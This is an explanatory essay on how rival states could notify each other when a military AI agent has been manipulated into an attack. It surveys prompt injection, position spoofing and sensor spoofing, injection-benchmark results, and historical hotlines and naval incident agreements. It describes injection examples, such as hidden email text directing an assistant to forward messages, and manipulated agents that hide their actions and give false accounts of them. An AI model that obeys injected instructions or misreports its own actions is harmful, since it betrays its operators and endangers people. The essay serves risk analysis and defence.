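# Hotlines and incident notification when a military AI agent may have been manipulated into an attack

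## What would a state need to tell a rival if its AI agent had been tricked into an attack?

Rival states use hotlines and incident notifications to tell each other about dangerous events that one of them might otherwise mistake for an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union set up the best-known ones during the Cold War, mostly with nuclear weapons and warships in mind. Neither rival wants an unintended war, so each has reason to explain its own accidents and to listen when the other does.

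Military AI agents add a new kind of event to the list. An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools, networks or weapons as well as producing text. It acts on the text and sensor data it receives, so someone who tampers with that input may be able to steer it. An *adversary-induced action* is a harmful action by a state's own AI agent that an outside party caused through such tampering. The outside party may be the rival state, a third state, or a group with no state behind it.

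The state that owns the agent would need to tell its rival quickly that the weapon was its own, that nobody in its command ordered the attack, that it has stopped the agent and any others like it, and that it suspects manipulation but cannot yet prove it or name a culprit. States have admitted to accidents before, but the claim of manipulation would be new and much harder for a rival to accept. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 on a link for AI incidents, so there may soon be a channel for such a message.

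### What the channels do in a crisis

Diplomats call these arrangements confidence-building measures. They are usually voluntary steps, such as notification or consultation, that lower the risk of war by misunderstanding without limiting weapons. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) lists historical examples, including direct call lines for nuclear crises, data exchanges on troop movements and invitations to watch military exercises. Governments can agree on such measures faster than on treaties, but they can also abandon them more easily.

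A **hotline** is a standing direct link between named offices of two governments or militaries, for use in a crisis. Each side knows whom to call, and the person who answers has some assurance that the caller is genuine. The caller still has to decide what to say, and the other side has to decide whether to believe it.

An **incident notification** is a message telling another state that a specified kind of event has happened, usually in an agreed format. The format requires a time, a place, a type of event and the steps already taken, so an officer will send something usable even in the middle of the night, and the officer who receives it will not have to guess at the tone. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, staffed offices in Washington and Moscow, exchange written notifications this way around the clock. However, a format covers only the kinds of events its drafters foresaw.

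Rules of behaviour, which come into play earlier, set out how forces should treat each other when they meet, for instance by keeping a safe distance and not pointing weapons at the other side's ships. The classic example is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. In a crisis, a captain can use such rules to recognise a breach and complain about it in terms that both navies already use.

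Regular consultation means scheduled meetings where officials from both sides review past incidents and revise the rules. These meetings are too slow to help during a crisis, but because of them, the two officers on the hotline may already have met, and their governments may already have argued about what counts as a malfunction.

A **notification channel** consists of the link, offices, formats and rules through which governments send incident notifications. People often call all of this "a hotline", which obscures that two governments can have a working telephone line but no agreed way to describe what has just happened.

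### How an agent comes to be misled

The best-studied way to manipulate an AI agent is through text. In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in material that the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its operator. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 model gives the example of an email with hidden text that directs an assistant to forward a month of internal messages. The attacker does not need to know whose assistant will open the email, because it works on any vulnerable agent that reads it. A military agent that reads shipping databases, radio transcripts or intelligence summaries is exposed in the same way, and could in principle pick up an instruction planted for a different target.

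An attacker can also trick an agent with false position data. A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from the timing of faint radio signals, and a transmitter that imitates those signals can make it report the wrong place. Ships also broadcast their identity and position by radio, and many of these messages carry no proof of who sent them. An agent that relies on either source may make decisions that would be reasonable if the data were correct.

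Sensor data can be false too. An outsider might change the scene in front of a camera or radar so that the software misclassifies it, or break into the link between the sensor and the agent and alter the data. Either could make a coastguard ship look like an attacker.

These routes leave different traces. Injected text changes what the agent is trying to do, and an investigator who finds the text can cite it as evidence. False positions and false sensor data change only the information the agent acts on, not its orders, so even an agent with excellent resistance to injected instructions could still fire on the wrong ship. Every step in its record may then look correct.

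### How often current agents fall for it

Measurements published in 2026 of how easily AI agents can be manipulated mostly cover injected text and civilian tasks such as email, coding and web browsing. They show that the best models have become much harder to manipulate, but that no model is immune.

The biggest test with human attackers was a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In each scenario the attacker controlled one piece of outside material, such as an email, a file or a web page. An attack generally counted as a success only if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and left no sign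 of it in its final reply to the user. There were 8,648 successes, with rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers seldom have these advantages, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

Gray Swan has since turned the most transferable attacks from its competitions into a fixed test. Anthropic reports that on 1,804 of these attacks, across 37 scenarios, attackers given one try succeeded 0.1% of the time against Claude Fable 5.1, and those given fifteen tries succeeded 1.0% of the time. Among other developers' models in that comparison, the lowest rate after fifteen tries was 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a rate of 8.5% after fifteen tries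 for GPT-6 Astra on a nearly identical set of 1,810 attacks, down from 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Testing against a fixed set of known attacks makes a defence look stronger than it is, though, because a foreign intelligence service would also try new ones. Anthropic also tested Fable 5.1 against an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained on the same 40 coding scenarios used in the test, with 200 attempts at each. Without the filters that screen incoming material for injections, 57% of attempts succeeded, and the attacker got through at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios. With the filters on, 13% of attempts succeeded, and the attacker got through at least once in 36 scenarios. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test. All the successes in the unfiltered run came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which serves as a fallback for some security-related requests. None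 of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. A military system that combines several models and older software could easily have a similar weak point.

No one knows how well any of these rates would apply to a patrol boat. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on 40 long computing tasks with 56 kinds of attack and found a mean attack success rate of 19.6%, but many of the models were small or old. When they replayed successful attacks on the same models in different agent software, only 22% worked again. Vulnerability depends on the whole system, so a rival cannot infer it from a published score.

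In June, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) made a point that may be more relevant to weapons. Writing about a test in which some 6,000 injection attempts had failed, he accepted that training had made the attacks much harder, but still advised against using an agent anywhere that a successful attack "could cause irreversible damage". An armed agent could cause such damage. If states arm agents anyway, strikes induced by an adversary should be rare but cannot be ruled out, so a state that reports one will be describing something its rival has good technical reason to think possible.

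### Three readings of the same strike

From the deck of the ship that takes the hit, the cause is invisible. The victim's commanders can read the strike in three ways.

The attack may have been *ordered*, meaning that someone in the other state's chain of command decided to fire. In that case more fire may follow, and every minute of waiting could lead to more deaths. It may have been a *malfunction*, a harmful action caused by the system's own faults without outside manipulation. The danger is then real, but there is no hostile plan behind it, and the sensible course is to keep clear and demand that the owner switch the system off. Or it may have been *adversary-induced*, meaning that someone other than the owner intended the attack and may still be active.

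Some unintended attacks involve neither manipulation nor malfunction. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, points out that an autonomous system can follow its programming without malfunctioning and still do something its commander would not have wanted from a human in the same position. In a message to the victim, such a case belongs with malfunctions, because no outsider caused it. It could happen in places such as the East China Sea, the South China Sea, Syria and the Strait of Hormuz, where CNAS notes that drones had already figured in escalatory incidents.

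Much of the existing vocabulary has no term for manipulation. Shoker and colleagues distinguish accidents, in which AI systems malfunction, from inadvertent escalation, in which leaders or operators use AI badly, and from unintentional conflict, in which uncertainty about how algorithms behave confuses the signals between states. None of these categories covers a deliberate effort to make another state's system fire. A duty officer using a notification form based on them would have to report the manipulation as an accident, which is not quite accurate, or leave the category blank.

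If a state admits that its weapon malfunctioned, the victim has some reason to believe it, because the admission is embarrassing and gains the state little beyond the hope of avoiding retaliation. The state also owns the boat, the software and the records, so it holds the relevant evidence. A claim of manipulation is harder to believe because it shifts the blame to someone else, and a state that had ordered the strike would find the same claim very convenient. The claim also depends on facts about that other party's conduct, which the state may not have for weeks.

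What the claim implies depends on who the culprit is, and here the caller is in trouble whichever way it turns out.

In the first hour, the state probably would not know who had manipulated its agent. It could tell its rival only that somebody had made its weapon attack, and the rival could neither check that claim nor act on it. The range of possible culprits is wide. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, December 2026) describes how the cloud business of the Chinese company Alibaba sent AI agents prompts that sought local data and the agents' operating instructions. Alibaba Cloud said the prompts were part of its measures against abuse and that it would stop. No weapons were involved, but the case shows that text aimed at other people's agents can come from a company with commercial motives, and that the company's nationality is weak evidence of whether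 a government was involved.

If the agent was tricked by a third state that would gain from a clash between the other two, the two rivals share an interest in finding out. But the state making the call would have to name a government on little evidence, and a wrong guess would start a dispute with that government too.

The worst case is that the state receiving the call is the one that tricked the agent. Explaining the attack then also means accusing the listener, who is still counting casualties. The officer who answers may not know about the manipulation, because a different service ran it, and will take the accusation as an insult. If the listener's leaders do know, they learn from the call that the manipulation worked and how much the victim has understood. If they are innocent, hinting at their guilt loses the goodwill the caller was seeking. A careful first message would therefore report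 suspected manipulation without suggesting who was responsible, even if the caller strongly suspects someone.

The state making the call may not know what happened either. Dziemian and colleagues included concealment in their test because people tend to see only an agent's final response, and a manipulated agent may give a plausible but false account of its actions. Detailed logs usually exist, but they are long and hard to inspect. In the test by Nguyen and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5 gave way to 26% of attacks but completed the user's real task in 94% of all attacked runs, so the owner could not tell from a finished task whether the agent had been manipulated. A manipulated military agent might similarly report a lawful engagement with a hostile craft, and its owner might pass that report on to the victim in good faith and later have to retract it.

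The owner is still responsible for the attack even if the victim believes that its agent was manipulated. The owner chose to arm a system that outsiders could deceive, and the victim is entitled to ask why and to want the rest of the fleet stopped until the owner answers.

### A hypothetical case: the patrol boat at 03:12

In this hypothetical example, two states, A and B, dispute a stretch of sea. A patrols it with armed uncrewed boats, each controlled by an AI agent (the patrol agent) that is allowed to fire without human approval if it classifies an approaching vessel as an attacker.

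One night somebody feeds the patrol agent on one boat a false position well inside A's waters and a false radar track that makes one of B's coastguard ships look like a fast attack craft closing in. At 03:12 the boat fires on the coastguard ship and hits it.

At 03:19 a watch officer in A notices that shore radar puts the boat several miles from its reported position. The officer checks the target and realises what it was. A second boat from A is heading for the area and will have the damaged ship within range at 03:50, so B's commander must choose a response by then.

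A has 31 minutes. It knows that its boat fired and that no person gave the order, and it has good reason to distrust the position data. It does not know whether anyone on the coastguard ship is dead or whether the second boat is receiving the same false data. It also does not know whether the data came from B, from a State C that would welcome a fight between A and B, or from somebody else. B's commander knows that one of A's boats has opened fire and that another is on its way.

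## How did the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement work, and does it cover uncrewed systems?

During the 1960s, American and Soviet crews routinely harassed each other on the open sea. They aimed weapons at each other's ships, shone searchlights at the bridge, flew low over the decks and "shouldered" (deliberately bumped) ships. Pedrozo (2012) describes two of the more serious cases in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*. Soviet warships collided with the destroyer USS Walker in the Sea of Japan while the Walker was trying to keep them away from an aircraft carrier operating its planes. On 25 May 1968, a Soviet Tu-16 bomber made several close passes by the carrier USS Essex in the Norwegian Sea, then crashed into the water as it came round again, killing its whole crew.

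A captain has very little time to decide whether a bomber coming in low is making a mock attack or a real one. The crash was also dangerous because the Soviet command could have concluded that the Essex had shot down its bomber.

The United States had already proposed talks in March 1968. The Soviet Union accepted only in November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and delegations met in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington the following May. Smith writes in *Incidents-At-Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* that the negotiation took just two nine-day sessions. He attributes the speed to the naval staffs who negotiated, because they discussed practical matters and avoided political attention. John Warner, the US Secretary of the Navy, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement on 25 May 1972, during President Nixon's summit in Moscow and four years to the day after the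 bomber crashed.

### What the text requires

Most of the agreement is about seamanship. Article II obliges both governments to instruct their captains to follow the international collision regulations, the "rules of the road" that also govern merchant ships. Article III adds rules for warships that meet. They must stay well clear of each other, must not hinder the manoeuvres of the other side's formations, and must not manoeuvre in formation where official traffic lanes are in force. A ship shadowing another must keep far enough away to avoid a collision and must not embarrass or endanger it. Ships must also keep out of the way of carriers launching or landing aircraft and of vessels taking on supplies under way.

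The article does not define "well clear" as a distance in metres. Pedrozo writes that Soviet negotiators wanted a fixed stand-off distance and the Americans refused. *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Raynova, 2016) records that the agreement instead set up a committee to consider whether fixed distances would be workable. The meaning of "well clear" therefore depends on how a competent captain would interpret it, given the sea and the ship's speed.

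The ban on simulated attacks matters most for avoiding a war by mistake. Under Article III, ships may not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, launch objects towards them or light up their bridges. Article IV requires aircraft commanders to use the greatest caution when approaching the other side's aircraft and ships, and forbids mock attacks, aerobatics over ships and dropping hazardous objects nearby. Once both navies have given up mock attacks, a captain who sees a gun swing towards the ship has better reason to take it seriously, which makes a real threat easier to recognise but an accidental one more dangerous.

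Captains also have to tell each other what they are doing, using the international code of signals and special signals the two navies agreed on, such as "I am engaged in oceanographic operations". They signal when they are about to launch aircraft and when submarines are exercising nearby. For larger hazards, such as a missile test, Article VI requires a radio warning to mariners and airmen, normally three to five days ahead.

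The agreement requires the two navies to exchange information about collisions, incidents that cause damage and "other incidents at sea" between their ships and aircraft. The US Navy gives its account to the Russian naval attaché in Washington, and the Russian navy gives its own to the American attaché in Moscow. An attaché is a naval officer posted to an embassy, so each account goes to someone who understands ships and can ask questions, without passing through a foreign minister.

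This exchange was not meant to be fast, whereas State A in the patrol boat example has 31 minutes. The agreement sets no deadline for the exchange, and the U.S. Navy's *Update to Navy-Wide OPTASK Visual Information* (2022) repeats the rule that American commands have 15 days to report a violation to their own headquarters.

Article IX provides for a meeting at least once a year to review how the agreement is working. Senior naval officers chair these meetings and go over the past year's incidents, but do not try to settle the political disputes behind them.

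The agreement's consultative committee found a gap at its first meeting. To fill it, the two sides signed a protocol in Washington on 22 May 1973, in which each promised not to make simulated attacks on the other's nonmilitary ships. Other governments later copied the arrangement. By 2023 Russia had similar agreements with 12 NATO members, Japan and South Korea, according to *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (Anthony, Su and Saalman, 2023). Most of the later agreements also forbid the dangerous use of lasers, which the 1972 text does not mention. Britain and Russia revised theirs in 2021 to adjust safe distances to modern weapons.

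### Did it reduce incidents, and why did it last?

The usual evidence that the agreement worked is a fall from 100 incidents a year to 40 within two years. Pedrozo takes this figure from an article by Eric McVadon, a retired American admiral, and does not explain who counted the incidents or what qualified as one. The two navies had no agreed list of forbidden acts before 1972, so the two numbers may not measure the same thing.

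Later counts have problems too. The US Navy's 2022 order says that its commands were underreporting incidents with Russia, and that an encounter can pass as "safe and professional" under one set of criteria and still violate the agreement. According to the order, the Navy wanted more reports because an incomplete record had weakened the American position at the annual meeting. Each side has an interest in bringing a long list of the other's violations, so a rise in the count could mean only that officers were reporting more of the incidents that occurred.

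The evidence that incidents declined is stronger than the evidence for how much they declined. In 1985 John Lehman, then Secretary of the Navy, said the frequency of incidents was "way down from what it was in the 1960s ...". During the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean in support of opposing allies. Pedrozo reports no serious incident between them and partly credits the agreement.

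The two navies might have calmed down even without the agreement. Warner and Gorshkov signed it at a summit when relations between their governments were generally improving, and incidents dropped immediately afterwards. The historian David Winkler, whose book is cited in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea*, attributes the earlier collisions to the Soviet naval build-up after the Cuban missile crisis. If so, a growing Soviet fleet was meeting an established American one in waters the Soviets had not used much before, and some of the friction might have eased as the crews got used to each other.

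This explanation fits the early 1970s reasonably well but later events less well. In spring 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States sent the USS Harlan County to watch Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. Winkler (2022) describes this episode in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*. The Americans alleged six violations in eight days, and two more incidents followed later that month. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review, due in Moscow on 12 May. A Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that the Soviets might claim the United States had breached the agreement. He also pointed out that the review existed to deal with such complaints, and the meeting went ahead.

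The Americans declined the lavish social programme that year. This annoyed their Soviet hosts, who kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan. Earlier Soviet delegations had toured New York and Newport, but the 1981 delegation visited the Smithsonian and a home and garden store in Virginia. The talks themselves stayed cordial.

Lehman gave the best evidence that these meetings changed behaviour. He told reporters in 1983 that when a type of Soviet harassment began to form a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next annual meeting "and those practices stopped". The Soviets complained about how American aircraft joined up with their bombers, and the Americans changed their procedures. Lehman was praising his own service's work, and nobody has published the Soviet minutes to compare with his account. But he described specific changes by both sides at a time when relations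 were bad, so general good will cannot explain them. The agreement probably did more to keep incidents down in the early 1980s than to cause the first drop.

The agreement lasted partly because the officers who met under it shared a profession and could treat a near miss as a problem of ship handling. They also mostly worked out of public view, which made it easier to concede a point. Anthony and colleagues show how hard that is when the press is present. In June 2021 the British destroyer HMS Defender sailed close to Crimea with journalists aboard, and its encounter with Russian ships and aircraft was widely publicised. Britain and Russia had an agreement under which they could have discussed the encounter privately, but by then the public was watching both governments.

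The two countries' interests also matched, since both had fleets on every ocean and wanted their warships to move freely. Pedrozo adds that the agreement gave the Soviet Navy prestige, because it now had a direct relationship with its American counterpart and the Red Army did not. The agreement did much less where the two countries' interests diverged. In February 1988 two American warships entered waters off Crimea to challenge a Soviet rule that foreign warships needed permission to pass, and two Soviet frigates deliberately bumped them. Each side was enforcing its own reading of the law, and a rule about keeping well clear could not settle which reading was right. The dispute ended 19 months later, when Moscow changed its position and signed a joint statement on the right of passage.

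The annual review meetings continued after the Soviet Union collapsed. Copp (2016) reported in *Navy chief* that the two navies stopped regular contact after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 but still held the annual review. As of early 2023, the most recent review had been in May 2021, according to Anthony and colleagues. But the U.S. Naval Institute's *Countering Russia at Sea* argues that Russia had strayed from the agreement in practice while reaffirming it every year.

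### Why the US-China arrangements are weaker

The United States and China have no full equivalent of the 1972 agreement. Their Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of January 1998 commits the two defence establishments to hold talks about safety at sea, but it sets no rules of conduct for captains or pilots.

The 1998 agreement had an early test on 1 April 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane about 70 miles off Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot was lost at sea. The damaged American plane landed on Hainan, where China held its crew for 11 days until the US ambassador negotiated their release. The two sides discussed the collision under the agreement months after the crisis ended, at a special meeting in Guam in September and a working group in Beijing in December.

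In 2013 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed to use the consultations to make encounters safer, and in November 2014 the two defence ministries adopted a memorandum with rules of behaviour. A supplement on encounters between aircraft followed in 2015. Also in 2014, officers from more than 20 navies, including those of the US and China, agreed on a nonbinding Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which sets out how ships should communicate when they meet. According to The Japan Times' *Despite agreements, risks linger of U.S.-China naval mishaps* (2015), most of the US-China protocols were also nonbinding and contained exceptions, and there was disagreement over what some of them meant.

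A deeper problem is that the United States and China want different things from an encounter. The United States holds that its ships and aircraft may gather intelligence in a foreign exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from a coast where the coastal state controls the resources. China considers these missions hostile and wants them to stop. A study from the National Defense University concludes that Chinese harassment is meant to raise the costs and risks of American surveillance until the United States changes its behaviour. If close passes are meant to feel dangerous, the government ordering them has little reason to follow a rule that makes them safe.

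Many of the vessels involved do not belong to a navy either. In March 2009, two Chinese cargo ships tried to snag the cable that the USNS Impeccable was towing, then stopped in front of the American ship and forced it to make an emergency stop. A naval intelligence ship was present, but civilian vessels carried out the dangerous manoeuvres. Pedrozo, a former US Navy lawyer who helped with the 1998 negotiations, concludes that even a full copy of the 1972 agreement would not have applied to them. He was arguing against such a copy, and some of his case is out of date, such as his fear that it would flatter a Chinese navy that then had no aircraft carrier. His point about civilian and law-enforcement vessels still holds, and it matters in the patrol boat example, where A's boat hits a ship belonging to B's coastguard.

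MarineLink reported in 2015 that American officials credited the newer rules with preventing any more encounters as severe as two in 2013 and 2014. In the 2014 encounter, according to the Americans, a Chinese fighter came within 9 metres of a US Navy plane. But by early 2023, Anthony and colleagues could cite American and Chinese aircraft coming within 6 metres of each other, and warships within 40 metres.

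### A drone over the Black Sea

None of these texts was written with uncrewed craft in mind. On 14 March 2023 a Russian fighter flew in front of an American MQ-9 drone in international airspace over the Black Sea, dumped fuel and then struck it, and the drone was destroyed. Shugart (2024), in *Uncrewed but Confident*, points out that the fighter would have violated the 1972 agreement if the American aircraft had carried a crew. Because the drone had no crew, the agreement's terms were not breached, although this was the clearest breach of its spirit in years.

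Shugart, a retired US submarine officer, finds the same gap in the newer rules. The definitions in the 2014 US-China memorandum and the multinational code both appear to leave out uncrewed warships. The gap comes partly from the law of the sea, which defines a warship by, among other things, its commissioned commander and disciplined crew.

A new definition would not be enough, because many of the rules protect people. The 2014 memorandum warns commanders not to shine lights at another ship's bridge or lasers at its personnel. It has no equivalent warning against blinding an uncrewed boat's sensors or jamming its control link, though that is how one would harass such a boat. The communication rules depend on somebody listening on the usual radio frequencies, which an uncrewed craft may not be equipped to do. Shugart wants governments to amend the rules and, among other things, agree on a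 way to announce that a craft is no longer under control.

He also sees an advantage in having no crew aboard. Governments may find it easier to absorb the loss of a machine than the death of a pilot, which can keep an incident from escalating. That may well have helped in March 2023. It helps much less if an uncrewed craft fires on a crewed ship.

Suppose A and B had copied the 1972 agreement word for word before the night of the attack. A's boat might not count as a ship, depending on how they read the definitions, and B's coastguard vessel is not part of a navy. The 1973 protocol might protect the coastguard vessel from a mock attack, but only if the boat's owner was bound by it. A could still send B's attaché a report, and would be wise to, but the text would give neither side a clear duty to report or a format for doing so.

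Lawyers could fix all of that with a few amendments, but it would be harder to replace the commander on whom the agreement depends. Its rules work only if a person on each ship knows where the ship is, what it is doing and why. Staying "well clear" requires that person's judgement, and a signal is useful only if the sender knows what the ship is about to do. When the two navies argued about an incident afterwards, each could ask its captain what he had meant by a manoeuvre, and he would know, even if he might lie about it.

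Even a human captain can now be wrong about where ships are. In 2017 at least 20 ships near the Russian port of Novorossiysk reported that their navigation systems placed them 32 kilometres from their true positions, perhaps because someone was imitating satellite signals. In June 2021 false tracking data showed HMS Defender and a Dutch frigate heading for the naval base at Sevastopol while both were in another port. People in that port could see that the data was wrong, but the agent on A's patrol boat has no outside observation like that to check its data against.

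Anthony and colleagues' definition of a naval incident excludes any deliberate act intended to cause harm. This is a sensible way to separate accidents from attacks when the person who acts is also the person who intends, but in the patrol boat case they are not the same. When B's attaché asks what the boat was trying to do, A's officers can offer only the agent's log, which records the boat as defending A's waters against a fast attack craft.

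## When a crisis came, did hotline calls get through, and did they help?

A report to a naval attaché can take days, which is too long for a commander who has to decide within half an hour. Governments set up hotlines for urgent messages, and the best-known one connects Washington and Moscow. The economist Thomas Schelling and Jess Gorkin, the editor of *Parade* magazine, suggested it to American officials in 1958, according to *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017). Talks began in 1962 but stalled until the Cuban missile crisis that October exposed how slow the ordinary channels were. The Soviet embassy in Washington sent its telegrams home through a Western Union messenger, and the ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled that the staff could only pray the messenger would not stop on the way to chat with a girl (quoted in Ruhl, 2024,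 *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*). The two governments signed the hotline agreement on 20 June 1963. The Stanley Center (2020) calls it their first bilateral arms control agreement.

### Why the link carried text

*Hot Line Agreement (1963)* describes two terminals with teletype machines, which print at one end what an operator types at the other, connected by a telegraph circuit through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. The link was never a red telephone. Each government had to keep its own part working and deliver messages promptly to its leader. Service began on 30 August 1963 with test messages. Washington sent the sentence about the quick brown fox and the lazy dog, followed by the ten digits, because together they use every letter and number on the keyboard.

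Schelling's generation first imagined the hotline as a telephone. Simon and Simon explain that officials turned against this idea because a leader on the telephone might lose his temper, phrase something badly or decide too fast, and an interpreter might make a mistake. A printed message gives both sides time to think and gives advisers a text to reread. When a Soviet message in June 1967 threatened action, Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, checked the Russian text to make sure it contained the words "including military".

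Translation caused little delay when Moscow sent a hotline message on the evening of 6 June, according to the source notes in the State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*. The Soviet operators sent it at 6:07 p.m. Washington time, and it arrived at 6:10. A translator had finished a sight translation by 6:12, and President Johnson had the message at 6:15. A rough written translation followed at 6:17 and the official one at 6:38. Johnson could therefore start thinking about his reply about twenty minutes before the official translation was ready.

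### June 1967 and the aircraft flying towards the Liberty

For almost four years the two governments used the link only for New Year's greetings, according to The Liberty Incident's *Hot Line*. Then, on 5 June 1967, war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours, and the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, sent Johnson the first substantive message. The American terminal turned out to be in the Pentagon, so Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, had the line extended to the White House. The American operators asked their colleagues in Moscow how to address Kosygin and, following their answer, addressed Johnson's first reply to "Comrade Kosygin". In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Thompson recalls that Dobrynin later told him the Russians had wondered whether the President was making fun of them.

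The two leaders exchanged 19 messages in six days. The most relevant here concerns the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship that Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked off the Egyptian coast on 8 June. The American documents reprinted in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration* let us reconstruct what happened fairly exactly, in Washington time.

The Pentagon's command centre learned of the attack at 9:11 a.m. The commander of the US Sixth Fleet had ordered two carriers to send eight armed aircraft with fighter escort, and had authorised them to destroy the attackers if necessary. He expected the aircraft to take off at about 9:45 and arrive an hour and a half later. Nobody in Washington knew yet who the attackers were. The Soviets could easily have mistaken the flight for American entry into the war, since Egypt had been claiming for days that American carrier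 planes were bombing it.

At 10:15 Foy Kohler, a senior State Department official, telephoned the Soviet embassy to say that the aircraft were going only to investigate. At 10:45 the command centre received a message from the American attaché in Tel Aviv that Israel had attacked the ship by mistake and was apologising. Kohler rang the embassy again at 11:00 to pass this on, and at about the same time Johnson approved a hotline message, which left at 11:17 and reached Moscow at 11:24. In it, Johnson told Kosygin that Israeli forces had apparently torpedoed the ship in error, that "investigation is the sole purpose of this flight of aircraft", and that he hoped Kosygin would let the proper parties know. Kosygin replied at 12:20 that he had passed the message to President Nasser of Egypt.

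Governments seldom explain an alarming movement of their own forces to a rival while they believe it is still going on. Thompson called the hotline message about the attack "a very successful use of the hot line" and said it had made a big impression on the Russians. Kohler's first call had reached the embassy an hour before the message, but Simon and Simon write that Kosygin first learned of the attack from the hotline.

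The message was less accurate than its reputation suggests. The fleet had estimated that the aircraft would arrive at 11:15, two minutes before the message left Washington. They did not arrive, because at 10:40 the fleet commander had ordered the carriers to recall all strikes. Johnson was therefore describing a flight that his navy had called off 37 minutes earlier. The pilots had also been given permission to do more than the word "investigation" suggests.

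None of this did any harm in 1967, since the truth was more reassuring than the message. In the patrol boat case, an inaccurate message could easily do harm. If A's government tells B that it has stopped the second boat, but the boat has not received or has ignored the order, B will see the boat keep coming and conclude that the whole message was a trick.

Two days later Kosygin used the same link to threaten that the Soviet Union would act on its own, by military means if necessary, unless Israel stopped its advance in Syria within hours. He warned that this could lead to a clash between the superpowers. Johnson's advisers worried that an overly polite reply would look like backing down, but he sent a calm one with no counter-threat. The two sides exchanged six messages in just over three hours. Simon and Simon conclude that Moscow treated the hotline as one diplomatic tool among many, and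 they only partly accept Johnson's later claim that it had eased tensions.

### No answer

The United States and China have two publicly known crisis hotlines. The Beijing-Washington hotline, which dates from 1998, connects the two leaderships, and the Defense Telephone Link, added in 2008, connects their militaries.

American officials have had trouble reaching Beijing by hotline during crises. Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, report that calls on the leaders' line went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after the Hainan collision in 2001. The Defense Telephone Link was inactive when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, and when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023. China did not formally suspend the link either time. But it cancelled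 several other military talks after Pelosi's visit, and Karson and Koh see the silence as part of the same show of displeasure.

The Belgrade case closely resembles the patrol boat case because the caller's weapons had hit the other state's people and the caller wanted to say it was a mistake. A government in B's position may not want to take that call, because it would receive an explanation, and perhaps an apology, before its leaders had agreed on what they think happened or what they want in return. If they are angry, refusing the call is also an easy way to show it.

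Beijing may also have had a strategic reason not to answer. If it wants American surveillance flights near its coast to feel risky, as the American study of Chinese harassment argues, then a reliable hotline for calming tensions after accidents would make them feel safer. This remains a guess, because the leaders who decided not to answer have not explained why, and the accounts of unanswered calls come from the American side.

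The telephones worked, so better equipment would not fix these problems, but a second route might. In 1967 the Americans used the Soviet embassy in Washington, their own embassy in Moscow and the hotline on the same morning, so the failure of any one would have mattered less.

### The wrong person

In Syria, someone answered the hotline, but not the officer the caller wanted. On 17 September 2016, aircraft of the American-led coalition against Islamic State bombed Syrian government troops near Deir ez-Zor, mistaking them for Islamic State fighters. Russian officers, whose country was fighting on the Syrian government's side, had a telephone line to the coalition's air operations centre. The two militaries had set it up to keep their aircraft out of each other's way.

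The coalition used the line to warn the Russians before the strike, which it had never done before, but it gave them the wrong location. Air Force Times (2016) reports an error of about three kilometres, which may be why the Russians raised no objection.

The bombing began at 3:55 p.m. local time. At 4:25 a Russian officer called to warn that it was hitting Syrian soldiers. The usual American contact was on the other side of the base. The officer who answered offered to take a message, but the Russians hung up, the chief investigator, Brigadier General Richard Coe, told reporters (CNN, 2016). They called again, but the contact was still away. They again declined to leave a message and went on hold.

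The official inquiry confirms the delay. In *U.S Air Forces Central Command completes Dayr Az Zawr investigation* (2016), CENTCOM, the American command responsible for the region, describes "a critical delay of 27 minutes" while the Russians waited for a familiar counterpart. Fifteen strikes took place in that time, about two-fifths of the 37 reported by Air Force Times and the inquiry's written summary, or nearly half of the 32 that Coe gave in a quote to CNN. The coalition stopped as soon as it understood the message, and its aircraft had ceased fire by 4:56, about half an hour after the first call. A has roughly that long before its second boat comes within range.

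The inquiry relied on overhead video and could confirm only 15 deaths. Russia reported 62, and the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights, a monitoring group, reported more than 80.

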